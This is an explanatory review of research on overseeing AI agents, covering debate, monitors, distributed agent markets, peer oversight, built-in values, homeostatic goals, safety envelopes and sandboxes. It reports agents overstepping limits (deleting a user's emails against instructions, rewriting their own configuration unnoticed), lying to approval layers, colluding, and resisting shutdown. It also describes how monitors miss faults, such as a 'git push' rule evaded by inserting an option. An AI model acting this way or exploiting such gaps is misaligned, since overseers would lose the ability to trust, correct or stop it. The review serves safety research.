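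People may gain more from debate than weaker AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people across five experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, with about half starting from a false belief. Reading a debate between two AI models raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from one AI adviser did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

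This gives only modest support for keeping a person as the judge. People still chose the wrong answer more than 40% of the time after a debate. Both AI models were more accurate than people, though neither model had been given a false belief at the start.

The best method may also change as the gap widens. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI advisers worked through their disagreements together instead of arguing for opposite sides. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3% worse.

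### Who supplies the standard

Someone has to decide what counts as an error, however capable the monitors become. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that this standard must come from outside the system. They call the point where it enters an "anchor".

In their central proof, two runs of a system leave identical records, but the system keeps to its goal in one and drifts from it in the other. A monitor that reads only the record must give both runs the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding monitors that read the same record cannot help. Li and colleagues give the example of a bibliography reference, which looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists, so checking this requires a search of the literature.

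The deleted emails show how this could happen to an agent. One user might tell an agent to wait and another might tell it to go ahead, and compaction could leave the same summary in both cases. A monitor that reads only the summary could not distinguish the deletion that breaks the rules from the one that doesn't, so it would also need the original instruction or an answer from the user.

Li and colleagues also calculate how far apart outside checks can be. If each step is correct with probability at least p, given that the earlier steps were correct, a run of L steps is entirely correct with probability at least pᴸ. With p = 0.95, the longest run that keeps this bound above one half is 13 steps. With p = 0.99, it is 68. More reliable agents therefore need fewer checks, although Li and colleagues would still place one before any serious action that cannot be undone.

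None of this requires a person to perform each check. A database can confirm that a paper exists, and a program can check a mathematical proof against fixed rules. On this account, people are indispensable because only they or their institutions have the authority to set and revise the goal, and because someone must answer for the result. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a fare, the airline told a tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal rejected the argument. Li and colleagues add that a person who signs off a decision needs enough evidence, time and power to refuse, or that person will simply take the blame.

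The proof establishes that some judgements need outside information, but the claim about human authority depends on Li and colleagues considering only AI systems that serve human purposes. Even for these systems, their argument counts only against removing human authority altogether. It allows for "people or institutions", so it does not favour one central body over several.

### When monitors share the agents' faults

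The main objection to relying on monitors is that they may fail on the same cases as the agents. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how this can happen when one family of models writes, defends and tests software. The builder introduces a flaw that the whole family tends to overlook, so the defender misses it and the tester never looks for it. Claude Code is open to this risk because its classifier is by default another Claude model.

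Buying the monitor from a different company may not prevent shared errors. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) compared AI judges from different vendors that were checking agents' actions and found that their errors tended to coincide. Earlier research cited in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) suggests that the overlap grows as models become more capable. If so, more capable monitors might make fewer mistakes but also be less likely to catch one another's.

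Looking inside the models has not stopped AI overseers from making the same mistakes either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* tested pairs of overseers that judged the same claims. When the overseers relied on probes of their internal activity instead of their written answers, the share of false claims that both accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. The probes did better because they were more accurate, but their errors coincided at least as much as those in the written answers.

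Defenders reply that layers of safeguards still help if they fail in different ways. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) accepts that extra layers add nothing if they always fail together, and concludes that researchers should often prefer a safeguard with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that shares the weaknesses of the others.

Auto mode has some of this variety. An ambiguous remark from the user can mislead the classifier, but it has no effect on a rule that requires approval for commands beginning "git push". That rule misses the command if the agent inserts an option between the two words, whereas the classifier is meant to judge a command by what it does.

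Before adding a second monitor, the firm could test whether it catches different faults from the first by planting known faults in its agents' logs and counting how many get past both. A new monitor that caught only half the faults would still be worth having if that half included most of those the existing monitor missed.

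## The case for spreading oversight across agents and institutions

The designs in the previous section suit a firm that owns all the agents involved. The five reviewers can set rules for the firm's 200 agents, read their logs and switch them off. They can do none of this to a supplier's agent, even while it negotiates a contract with one of the firm's. Advocates of distributed oversight therefore want safety to come mainly from rules for how agents deal with one another, enforced by many parties.

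Agents can also cause harm together even when each does its own job well. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical Friday evening in San Francisco when competing AI booking services make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms treat the bookings as real demand. Restaurants that appear fully booked have empty tables, and hundreds of people cannot get dinner.

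### General ability without a general system

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) develops this concern into a full proposal. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system that can do any task people routinely do. Tomašev and colleagues argue that general ability may first appear in a network of lesser agents, which they call a "patchwork AGI". Most safety research assumes instead that one developer will build AGI and can test it before release.

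In their example, agent A prepares a financial report by asking agent B to find news and company filings, agent C to extract the figures and agent D to analyse the trends with code. Agent A then writes the summary. None of the four could have produced the report alone, so tests of each agent would miss what the group can do. In a larger network, agents could find and hire one another in combinations no developer had planned. A better program for assigning tasks could suddenly raise the network's abilities, and people might not notice at once. Nobody would own the whole network, so nobody would automatically have a full record of its activity or a switch to stop it.

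Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks because specialised agents are cheaper, and few routine tasks justify the price of the most powerful model. They also point out that most single models at the time could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. Leading models now often finish tasks that take a person a day or more, which makes the forecast less certain. But the proposal does not depend on that forecast, since it also covers markets of generally capable agents.

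### Four layers of protection

Tomašev and colleagues assume that any single safeguard will sometimes fail, so they combine four layers:

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Make harmful dealings difficult or expensive | Verified identities, deposits, restricted access |
| Baseline agent safety | Keep unreliable agents out | Resistance to attack, a working shutdown mechanism |
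| Monitoring and oversight | Find problems that the rules did not anticipate | Live risk indicators, trained human overseers, test attacks |
| Regulation | Supply authority from outside the market | Liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power |

The market would be a "sandbox", an environment partly separated from the rest of the economy. In an earlier paper, *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe this separation in terms of permeability, meaning how far events inside the sandbox can affect the outside world and vice versa. A completely sealed market would be safe but useless, while a completely open one would amount to letting agents join the human economy. They think the world is drifting towards the open kind without anyone having chosen it.

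Market rules can change agents' behaviour without anyone reviewing it. If one agent fills a shared database with near-copies of existing text, searches become slower and less accurate for everyone. Tomašev and colleagues propose a fee that rises with the overlap, so an agent would pay a lot to add text that was 95% redundant and little to add something new and verifiable. Somebody still has to choose the formula, and a poor one could penalise useful redundancy, such as a second source that confirms a fact.

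### One risky transaction

Suppose the firm wants to move its customer records to a new server, and one of its agents hires an outside agent to do the work. Under the design in *Distributional AGI Safety*, the job would go roughly as follows:

1. **Identity.** The outside agent proves its identity with a cryptographic key, which a central directory links to its legal owner. Its registered role determines which databases and tools it may use.
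2. **Stake.** Because the job could do serious damage, the agent deposits a bond before accepting it.
3. **Gate.** The agent works inside the sandbox and reaches outside data only through approved channels. A person checks the transfer before it takes effect in the real world.
4. **Audit.** A ledger records each step in a form that reveals later tampering. An AI judge compares the result with the agreed terms, and a smart contract, a program that carries out such terms automatically, releases the payment if the result passes.
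5. **Penalty.** If the records leak, investigators use the ledger to trace the cause. If an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence, the bond goes to the firm or to an insurance pool. The market can also revoke the agent's credentials and freeze its other deposits.

The bond deters theft only if the owner's expected loss exceeds the gain from stealing. Suppose the outside agent's owner could sell the records for £5,000, and overseers catch one theft in four. Leaving aside lawsuits and lost reputation, a £10,000 bond creates an expected loss of £2,500, so theft is still profitable. The bond would have to exceed £20,000 to deter it. Better detection would allow a smaller bond, which matters because large bonds also keep out honest owners with little money.

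Human checks at the gate bring back the problem of the reviewers' queue. Tomašev and colleagues accept that the volume of transactions could make these checks infeasible, and that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers. To handle the volume, *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes much the same hierarchy as the CASE framework, with AI overseers at the bottom, automated adjudicators in the middle and human experts at the top. The adjudicators can freeze a suspect transaction while they gather evidence.

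### What stays central

In this design, the directory centralises information about who owns each agent, but decisions are more widely spread. Owners agree their own contracts, insurers set their own premiums, and several independent bodies of certified overseers can investigate and intervene. Someone still has to set the conditions for entering the market, however. The power to stop activity is also divided between authorised overseers, who can halt a single agent, and automatic circuit breakers (explained in the next section), which can slow one part of the market or pause all non-essential activity across it.

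Tomašev and colleagues would keep the exact triggers for intervention secret, because an agent that knew a threshold could stay just below it. But this secrecy would also make it harder for everyone else to check the monitors' operators.

The two papers differ on how to identify agents. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest identifiers that agents or their owners control without a central authority, whereas the later design has a central directory. The earlier paper also says that markets and centralised oversight are not opposed and could work together at different scales.

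The directory and the enforcement system are targets because they are central. A powerful group or a patchwork AGI that gained control of both could disable the safeguards or turn them against others. *Distributional AGI Safety* identifies this risk and calls for ways to keep the governors accountable, but doesn't specify them.

Distributed oversight therefore differs from central oversight only in degree. The firm's reviewers would no longer be the only ones able to stop agents, and fewer routine decisions would reach them, but a central authority could still shut down the market. Much of the system also has yet to be built. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends starting with supervised pilots, such as agents that manage a university campus's energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles.

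### When agents can stop one another

A market gives agents reasons to behave well but does not guarantee that any of them can prevent a particular harm. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) shows when such a guarantee is possible.

They call an agent responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point leading up to it, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented all harm no matter what the other agents did. A decision process has k-oversight if at least k agents are responsible, in this sense, for every harmful outcome.

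Their main example has three lakes and several factories that must each dump one load of pollutant. In the first version there are three factories, which act in order:

- F1 chooses between lakes A and B.
- F2 chooses between lakes B and C.
- F3 chooses between lakes C and A.

Two loads in one lake kill its fish. If F1 chooses A and F2 chooses C, F3 must add a second load to one of those lakes, so fish die whatever it does. F2 could have chosen B, but F3 could still have chosen A and killed the fish there. F1 could not have guaranteed safety either, since the other two could both have chosen C. No factory is responsible, which Mohsen and Naumov call a responsibility gap. Putting F2 and F3 under one company closes the gap, because that company can always place the three loads in different lakes. But no division of control gives this process two-oversight.

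The second version adds factories F4, F5 and F6, which have the same choices as F1, F2 and F3. The fish in a lake now die only if that lake receives four loads. One AI agent, Pink, controls the first three factories, and another, Purple, controls the last three. Pink can put one load in each lake. Since only two of Purple's factories border any one lake, no lake can then receive more than three loads. Purple can protect the fish in the same way, whatever Pink has done. The fish die only if both agents fail, so the process has two-oversight.

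In general, k-oversight protects against up to k − 1 faulty agents, even if they collude. At least k agents could have prevented any given harm, so if at most k − 1 are faulty, at least one of those k must be sound. However, the definition requires only that this agent has a preventive strategy. To prevent the harm, the agent must also recognise the danger and use the strategy in time. If Purple could have saved the fish but paid no attention, the fish still die, even though Purple counts as responsible.

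Counting agents can overstate the protection, because one fault could disable both Pink and Purple if they run the same model. The proof also assumes a complete map of the choices, their order and the outcomes that count as harmful. The firm could draw such a map for an ordinary payment, but an open-ended agent may find an action that is not on it.

Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of control achieves k-oversight, k agents are enough to achieve it. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds such a division or shows that none exists. Extra overseers therefore add nothing to the guarantee unless the process gives them the power to prevent harm.

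Majority voting, for example, does not provide even one-oversight. Suppose three of the firm's reviewers vote in turn on a fraudulent payment. If the first two approve it, the payment goes through however the third votes. Neither of the first two could have guaranteed to stop it either, because the other two reviewers can outvote anyone who rejects it. If each reviewer had a veto, the process would have three-oversight, but one faulty reviewer could then block every legitimate payment.

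### Separating powers among agents

Mohsen and Naumov compare peer oversight to separation of duty, a principle in information security that assigns critical steps of a process to different people. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) applies a similar idea to whole functions. In Ruan's terms, an agent has a "Logic Monopoly" if it can plan its work, carry it out and judge the result. Many systems instruct one agent to plan and another to check, but an agent can step outside its role by ignoring its instructions.

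Ruan's remedy has three branches. Agents legislate by breaking a job into tasks and writing the limits into a smart contract. Software and restricted worker agents carry out the tasks within those limits. Humans adjudicate, with access to the full record and emergency stops that override any contract. In the firm, agents could draft a refund policy, but separate software would pay only the refunds the policy allowed, so no agent could both change the policy and pay out under it. The reviewers could examine the record and halt payments.

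*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) extends the scheme to agents with different owners. Humans write founding contracts that agents cannot change, and they set the standards the system uses to evaluate agents. Within those limits, agents vote on budgets, deadlines and other working rules. Each agent has a traceable human owner, who receives its rewards and penalties. If the human adjudicators do not respond to an alarm, software freezes the suspect activity anyway.

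Ruan and Zhang claim that this can align the whole group "without top-down rules", although the founding contracts are themselves top-down rules. The design also relies on built-in "clerk" agents, which register members, run debates, inspect the process and turn decisions into code. Contracts limit the clerks' powers, but members do not elect the clerks, and Ruan and Zhang leave to future work how to relax the trust placed in them. They also assume that most owners are reasonable, which would not hold if most of them profited from the same abuse.

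Separating powers can still produce a bad decision if the information is false. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes a related design in which agents propose actions and a separate layer authorises them. Agents cannot edit the rules, and two people must sign any change. Yet an agent can still get approval under a sound rule by lying about the facts. If the refund agent reports that a customer has returned the goods, the software will pay even if the report is false. The confirmation should therefore come from the warehouse. Li and colleagues proved that monitors have the same need for outside information.

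Ruan also argues against relying on separate agreements between pairs of firms. The number of agreements would grow as quickly as the number of pairs in Williams's argument, and no two firms could see a problem spreading through the whole network. Ruan therefore wants a shared constitution, with records kept on a public blockchain, a ledger that no single party controls. Ruan accepts that an ordinary database is enough within one firm, and thinks a blockchain is necessary only where agents from unknown owners deal with one another across the internet. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, and the design uses NetX's own blockchain and token, so the argument for a blockchain also favours NetX's product.

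### Institutions inside one system

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) applies the idea within a single AI system. Chai compares a city where police must supervise every dealing between residents with one where property boundaries, contracts and traffic rules make it in most people's interest to behave well, and police deal with the exceptions. Chai likens training on human feedback to the first city, because people correct a model's outputs without changing how its parts work together.

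Chai's alternative divides a system into five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, which compete for computing resources. Suppose the system invents a plausible answer to save effort. The knowledge module detects a conflict with its stored facts, the rules module detects a breach, and the modules that produced the answer receive fewer resources in later rounds. Over time, fabricating answers loses those modules more resources than it saves. Chai offers this as an illustration and does not test it. The mechanism would also miss any fabrication that did not conflict with what the system had stored.

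In this arrangement, people would choose the modules, set the terms on which the modules compete, and watch for drift in the system as a whole. For example, if the rules module's share of resources fell almost to zero, the system would be losing its internal restraint. This is less work than reading every output, but Chai still regards human oversight as "a permanent structural requirement".

Chai aims for correctability because designers will make mistakes, circumstances will change, and the modules might settle into a stable but useless pattern, such as giving bland answers that conflict with nothing. Correctability requires that people can see how the system is balanced, that drift produces detectable signals, and that the system responds as intended when people adjust it.

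Correctability is close to the opposite of brittleness. Chai considers silent drift worse than misalignment from the start, because people may notice the drift too late. However, requiring detectable signals does not guarantee that a system will produce them.

### Collusion, blame and cost

Trivedi and colleagues consider the objection that spreading capability across many agents creates more points of failure. Agents can collude, become deadlocked or lower their standards to compete, and a single well-aligned system might be easier to oversee. Trivedi and colleagues reply that even a single system will interact with people, institutions and other algorithms after release, so its designers cannot avoid the problem of interaction. They add that a single system has no backup if its alignment is slightly wrong.

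This is a good argument against relying on one powerful AI, but a weaker one against relying on one human authority, because a central body can also write rules for many agents, as a financial regulator does for traders. Trivedi and colleagues accept that decentralisation alone guarantees nothing.

Collusion is hard to prevent because it does not always leave evidence of an agreement. Tomašev and colleagues would search transaction records for suspicious patterns, such as circular payments or price-fixing by supposedly independent agents, and would confiscate the colluders' bonds. But they cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high just by observing the market. Overseers would then have to infer collusion from the prices, which can also rise for innocent reasons. Peer oversight offers firmer protection where the choices are known in advance, but only if k is larger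 than the number of colluders.

Another objection is that when dozens of agents contribute to a harm, it may be impossible to say which one caused it. This is known as the problem of many hands. In response, both papers by Tomašev and colleagues cite corporate law, which can hold a company liable without identifying the employee at fault. Similarly, a court could treat a coordinated group of agents as one entity.

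However, a company usually has assets and a registered address, while agents that meet for one job may disperse afterwards. The directory, bonds and compulsory insurance would give the victim someone to pursue, so the legal reply depends on the central parts of the design. Mohsen and Naumov's method could remove responsibility gaps before any harm occurs. But their definition covers only the power to prevent harm, and a court might also ask whether the owner could have foreseen it.

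Safer agents may also lose business. Checks take time and computing power, so an agent that skips them can charge less. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, but they admit that the costs and risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance. Ruan would build the checks into the market's infrastructure, so no agent could gain an advantage by skipping them.

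Trivedi and colleagues argue that competition favours cooperation only under certain conditions, in reply to people who expect it to solve this problem by driving out agents that behave badly. These conditions include repeated dealings between partners who can recognise and punish one another before the damage mounts up. An owner can avoid that punishment by relaunching a disgraced agent under a new name. A directory that links every agent to its owner would make this harder.

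Ruan's reply works only for agents inside the market, and a customer could still hire a cheaper agent outside it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest in *Virtual Agent Economies* that the law might have to ban dealings with unregistered agents. They also point out that no single actor controls how open the agent economy becomes. Governments would have to act together, or unsafe agents could operate from a country without the ban.

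## The case for built-in values and bounded environments

Central and distributed oversight both depend on someone noticing when an agent misbehaves. A third response relies less on detection. Developers can try to give an agent values that lead it to avoid harm without supervision, or they can limit the damage any agent could do, whatever its values. In the firm, the refund agent might have values that lead it to reject false claims, or it might pay from an account that never holds more than £500.

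### Values the system holds itself

In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose combining external oversight with inner values for future AI systems that are far more capable than people and whose work nobody could check directly.

For external oversight, automated tools would look for points where a system's values differ from people's, explain the cause and suggest corrections, but people would make the final decision. To develop built-in values, the system would first need a sense of self, including an awareness of how its actions affect others. It would then learn to infer what others think and feel, and to treat their interests as its own. Zeng and colleagues compare this to teaching a child, and they think it has to begin while people can still control the system. They cite early experiments, by researchers including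 some of their own team, in which agents put others' interests before their own.

Each part should make up for a weakness in the other. A system that only obeys rules may not understand their purpose, so it can fail in situations the rule-writers did not foresee, while a system that relies only on its own moral sense may resolve a dilemma in a way people would reject. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, helps a system interpret a vague request, but it also helps the system deceive its overseers.

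Human values would also change under the proposal by Zeng and colleagues. They suggest that people should respect the privacy of advanced AI systems and adapt their laws, while the systems accept constraints and protect human safety. They concede that there is "no guarantee" of harmony, and that the whole effort would fail if either side failed.

Mutual adjustment could make drift harder to recognise. If the firm's agents gradually stopped asking customers for permission to read old messages, and customers and reviewers got used to it, the agents and the people would agree more and more, although nobody had decided to drop the rule. A dated copy of the old rule would reveal the change, but someone would still have to judge whether it was an improvement and have the power to reverse it.

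### Aiming for enough

A less ambitious approach changes the shape of an agent's goals. Living things keep quantities such as body temperature within a range, a process called homeostasis, and too much harms them as surely as too little. Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues that AI agents should pursue several goals of this kind instead of maximising one. With two goals, a simple score is

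−w₁(x₁ − s₁)² − w₂(x₂ − s₂)²,

where each x is the current amount, each s is the target and each w is the importance of that goal. The best possible score is zero.

Suppose the firm's purchasing agent should keep 100 boxes and 100 rolls of tape in stock, with both weights equal to 1. It has 80 boxes and 100 rolls.

| Order | Boxes | Rolls | Total items | Homeostatic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 100 | 180 | −400 |
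| 20 boxes | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| 20 rolls | 80 | 120 | 200 | −800 |
| 1,000 boxes | 1,080 | 100 | 1,180 | −960,400 |

The homeostatic agent orders 20 boxes and stops, whereas an agent that maximised total items would choose the last order and keep ordering. Squaring each shortage also favours balance, because the agent loses 400 points if it is short of 20 boxes but 200 if it is short of ten boxes and ten rolls.

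Pihlakas argues that such an agent can rest once it has met its targets, and then has little reason to resist new ones. The argument is weaker before the agent has met them, because an agent that still lacks 20 boxes could improve its score by avoiding shutdown until they arrive. Pihlakas also lists unsolved problems, such as how to build an agent that neither resists a change of target nor manipulates people into making one, and how to handle a target that the agent can never reach, which might absorb all its effort.

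One reader of the post objected that a mild agent might build a ruthless one. An agent that wants exactly 100 paperclips and dislikes effort could copy its own code without the dislike of effort, then leave the copy to guard the paperclips. Pihlakas agreed, but replied that a well-built agent would have other goals that the copy might damage, and would be accountable for what the copy did. Pihlakas considers homeostasis necessary but not sufficient for safety.

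Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models could follow targets like these. At each of 100 steps, a model chose how much to add to a quantity that also rose or fell at random. The model could not subtract, and it lost points when the quantity was more than 10 away from its target. With one quantity, both models tested, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, largely succeeded.

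When there were two quantities, both models sometimes pushed one far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini was close to both targets at step 41, but it then kept adding to the second quantity, which finished 227 above its target. By then the model was losing about 2,270 points a step for the excess and gaining 9 from its last additions. In another run, the excess reached almost 11,000.

Critics use "brittleness" to mean a good start followed by a runaway. But Pihlakas and Kuriakose do not report how often the runaways occurred, and both models are small and old by current standards. Neither model had been trained to prefer a range, so the experiment shows that describing a target to a model may not be enough. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest training models on goals with diminishing returns, which has not yet been tested.

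Other designs enforce the target from outside the model. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that steers a model's answers as it writes them to be as helpful as possible while keeping harmlessness above a threshold. On one safety dataset, it beat the leading rival method by 22.3% on helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4, and still met the threshold. *Gubernaut* (2026) puts a controller around a model to keep its replies calm under hostile pressure. A small appraisal model turns each exchange into numbers, which fixed code uses to adjust the instructions for the next reply. The controller can still go wrong if the appraisal model misjudges an exchange, although the fixed code cannot drift.

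Designers must also decide what an agent should do when it is far from its target. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) gives two options, both found in animals. The agent can become more cautious, or it can explore more widely, as a hungry animal takes risks to find food. Wider exploration could make an agent least predictable when something has already gone wrong.

### Evolving agents without a reward

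Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, would go further and stop giving AI systems human-written goals. Zare calls this the "OMEGA Shift", from optimisation to emergence, and proposes an artificial ecology in which small programs live on a grid and feed on streams of data. A program gains energy by compressing data accurately and uses it for computation and upkeep. Programs that run out of energy disappear, while those with a surplus reproduce with random changes. Programs that feed on random noise should die out because noise cannot be compressed.

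Because no human scores the programs, Zare argues, they cannot learn to flatter a judge or exploit a gap between a score and what people intended it to measure. Researchers lose direct control, however, since they choose the data, the energy costs and the mutation rate but not what evolves. Zare compares them to an ecosystem manager who can regulate water and soil but cannot dictate which species will thrive. Zare considers the trade-off worthwhile, but admits that the approach does not guarantee safe behaviour and that complex programs might develop goals of their own.

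The bargain looks doubtful as a safety measure. Zare wants harmful behaviour to be "energetically unsustainable", but under the energy rule programs lose energy only through computation and upkeep. A program that deceived people and compressed data well would prosper. Penalising harm would require someone to define and measure it, which would reopen the gap between the score and the intention. None of Zare's six predictions for a first experiment concerns harm. One is that separate runs will produce very different populations. If so, an overseer who had approved one population would know little about the next.

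### Who checks the values?

The main objection to built-in values is that someone outside the system has to check whether it has them, and keep checking in case they change. The values may also be shallow. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) cites research where safety training mostly affected the first few word fragments of an answer, and other research where later training removed safe behaviour almost by accident. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) argues that agents with a strong drive to be helpful will put finishing a task ahead of following safety rules when it is hard to do both.

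Testing can catch some of this, but detecting rare failures takes many tests. If the refund agent passes 300 tests chosen at random from its ordinary work, the reviewers can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. At the 20,000 actions a day assumed earlier for all the firm's agents, a 1% failure rate would mean 200 bad actions a day. To lower that limit to one a day with the same confidence, the agents would have to pass about 60,000 tests. Even then, the limit would apply only to work like that in the tests, and an open-ended agent takes on other kinds of work. A later section examines how far objectives drift in practice.

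Defenders can reply that even imperfect values can reduce the burden on overseers. Suppose the firm's agents would attempt 100 harmful actions a month, and a monitor would catch 80 of them. If better values prevented 90 of the 100 and the monitor still caught 80% of the rest, two would get through instead of 20. The remaining ten might be unusually hard to spot, because agents and monitors can share blind spots. But if the monitor caught only half of them, five would get through, which is still far fewer than 20.

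Another reply is that a mistake in the target of a homeostatic goal does limited damage. If someone sets the target at 110 boxes instead of 100, the firm buys ten boxes too many. The damage stays limited only while the agent keeps to the target, and GPT-4o mini's runaway behaviour shows why a firm might also want software that blocks orders that would exceed it.

### Safety envelopes

Such a limit works without any knowledge of the agent's values, but whoever sets it has to know something about the environment. In *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, Manheim (2018) argues that machine-learning systems act so much faster than people that having a person approve every decision removes much of the reason for using them. Manheim instead proposes a "safety envelope", a set of limits within which the system may act freely.

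The strongest envelopes come with a proof that staying inside them is safe. In Manheim's example, a self-driving car may drive in any way that keeps it far enough behind the car in front to stop in time, even if that car brakes as hard as physically possible. If every car follows rules of this kind, they will never collide.

The proof depends on assumptions about how well each car brakes. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The front car can slow by 8 metres per second every second. The car behind takes half a second to react and can slow by 6. It covers 15 metres before braking and 75 while braking, whereas the front car stops in about 56, so the safe gap is about 34 metres. If worn brakes mean that the car behind can slow by only 3, it needs a gap of about 109 metres, and a car that kept to the 34-metre rule could crash. The proof would still be valid, but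 one of its assumptions would be false. Nobody could write the equations for most of what the firm's agents do, such as answering an angry customer.

Manheim therefore proposes a dynamic safety envelope, whose limits people revise as conditions change. For example, a program that bans accounts for spreading automated propaganda could learn to ban innocent accounts if an opponent posts messages designed to trick it. Software that detects a sudden change in the messages could pause the program, or keep the new messages out of its training until someone has reviewed them. People then have to keep up only with changes in the environment, not with every ban. A regulator or an industry body could also set the limits instead of the program's owner. Manheim knew of no such system in 2018 and called the idea a stopgap.

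A dynamic envelope depends on an estimate of normal behaviour, and slow changes can become part of that estimate. If the firm pauses its refund agent whenever weekly refunds rise more than 20% above the previous week's, growth of 5% a week will never trigger a pause, although refunds will more than triple in six months. Comparing each week with a fixed starting point would trigger a pause in the fourth week. It would also do so if sales were growing at the same rate, so a person would have to investigate.

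### Circuit breakers, sandboxes and rollback

A circuit breaker automatically slows or halts activity when a measurement crosses a threshold, as stock exchanges do after a sharp fall in prices. It needs only a measurement that changes when something goes wrong, not a model of how the system works. Manheim warns that a circuit breaker gives much less assurance than a proof.

*Prime Agent* (2026) describes software that runs agents on long tasks with preset limits on turns, text processed and time elapsed. These limits stop an agent that runs too long, but not one that deletes a database in its first minute. A circuit breaker can also miss harm that is spread across several agents. If the firm halts any agent that refunds more than £2,000 in an hour, ten agents could together pay out almost £20,000 in that hour without any of them being halted. Halting an agent can also do damage, for example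 if it happens after a customer has paid but before the order goes through.

A sandbox keeps an agent's work away from the outside world until the work passes a check. For example, an agent that edits a firm's software would work on a copy, and its changes would reach the live system only after passing a set of tests. The designers have to know every route out of the sandbox, and they may overlook one, such as a log file that another agent reads and acts on. They also have to know what a dangerous result looks like. The more inventive the agent is, the more likely it is to produce a flaw that nobody wrote a test for.

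An agent can make its actions reversible by moving emails to a folder that empties after 30 days instead of deleting them, or by holding a payment for a day before sending it. If the OpenClaw agent that forgot its user's instruction had moved emails this way, it would have caused an inconvenience instead of a loss. Rollback restores a whole system to an earlier saved state.

Both methods work only if someone notices the problem in time. When another OpenClaw agent added instructions to its own configuration file, nobody noticed for two weeks, so a firm that kept backups for one week would have had no clean copy left. Rollback also undoes good work. At 20,000 actions a day, someone would have to discard or sort through 280,000 actions after two weeks. Some effects, such as a leak of customer records, cannot be undone.

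Saved versions have another use when an agent repeatedly revises itself. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents*, which draws on work with medical text, warns that intervening to correct such an agent can make it worse. It recommends letting the agent run and then picking the best version. This is reasonable in a sandbox, where bad versions do no harm, but it requires a good definition of "best". If 2% of patients have a condition, a version that never reports it is right 98% of the time, so choosing by overall accuracy could select a useless version.

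### What the limits cost

Limits can also exclude the discoveries that make open-ended systems worth having. Zare cites experiments by Stanley and Lehman on mazes in which the direct route to the exit is misleading. A search that rewarded progress towards the exit got stuck, while one that rewarded new behaviour found ways through. A designer who allowed only moves that seemed to lead towards the exit would have ruled out those solutions.

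A bounded environment restricts a search more when the search needs more contact with the outside world. FunSearch, the program that discovered a new way to pack items into bins, could try a million ideas inside a computer because software could score each one, so a sandbox would hardly have restricted it. An agent looking for better ways to negotiate with suppliers has to deal with real suppliers at some point, and any cap on what it may offer rules out some of the deals it might have found.

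The firm could relax its limits as the agent builds a good record, for instance by raising the refund account from £500 to £1,000 after three months without a mistake. However, a good record on small claims may not carry over to larger ones, which could attract more determined fraud. Someone would still have to judge when to relax the limits, so bounded environments reduce the work of oversight without removing it.

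### Slowing development until oversight catches up

Governments or companies could limit how fast new models arrive instead of limiting what each agent can do. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing improvements in AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

In November, Amodei (2026) turned this into legislative proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mowshowitz (2026) lists Amodei's five principles in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with employee-level access, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

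A speed limit helps only if it leaves enough time for the checks. If the firm had to wait 90 calendar days before each upgrade of its agents, its five reviewers could not finish their 80-working-day round in time unless monitors shortened the work. Examining a frontier model is a different task, and nobody knows how long it would take to establish that one is safe. Slowing the release of new models would also do little about agents already in use, which can keep accumulating notes and changing their own instructions.

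Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks much more time is needed, estimating that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. That is far longer than the United States' lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an agreement. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind.

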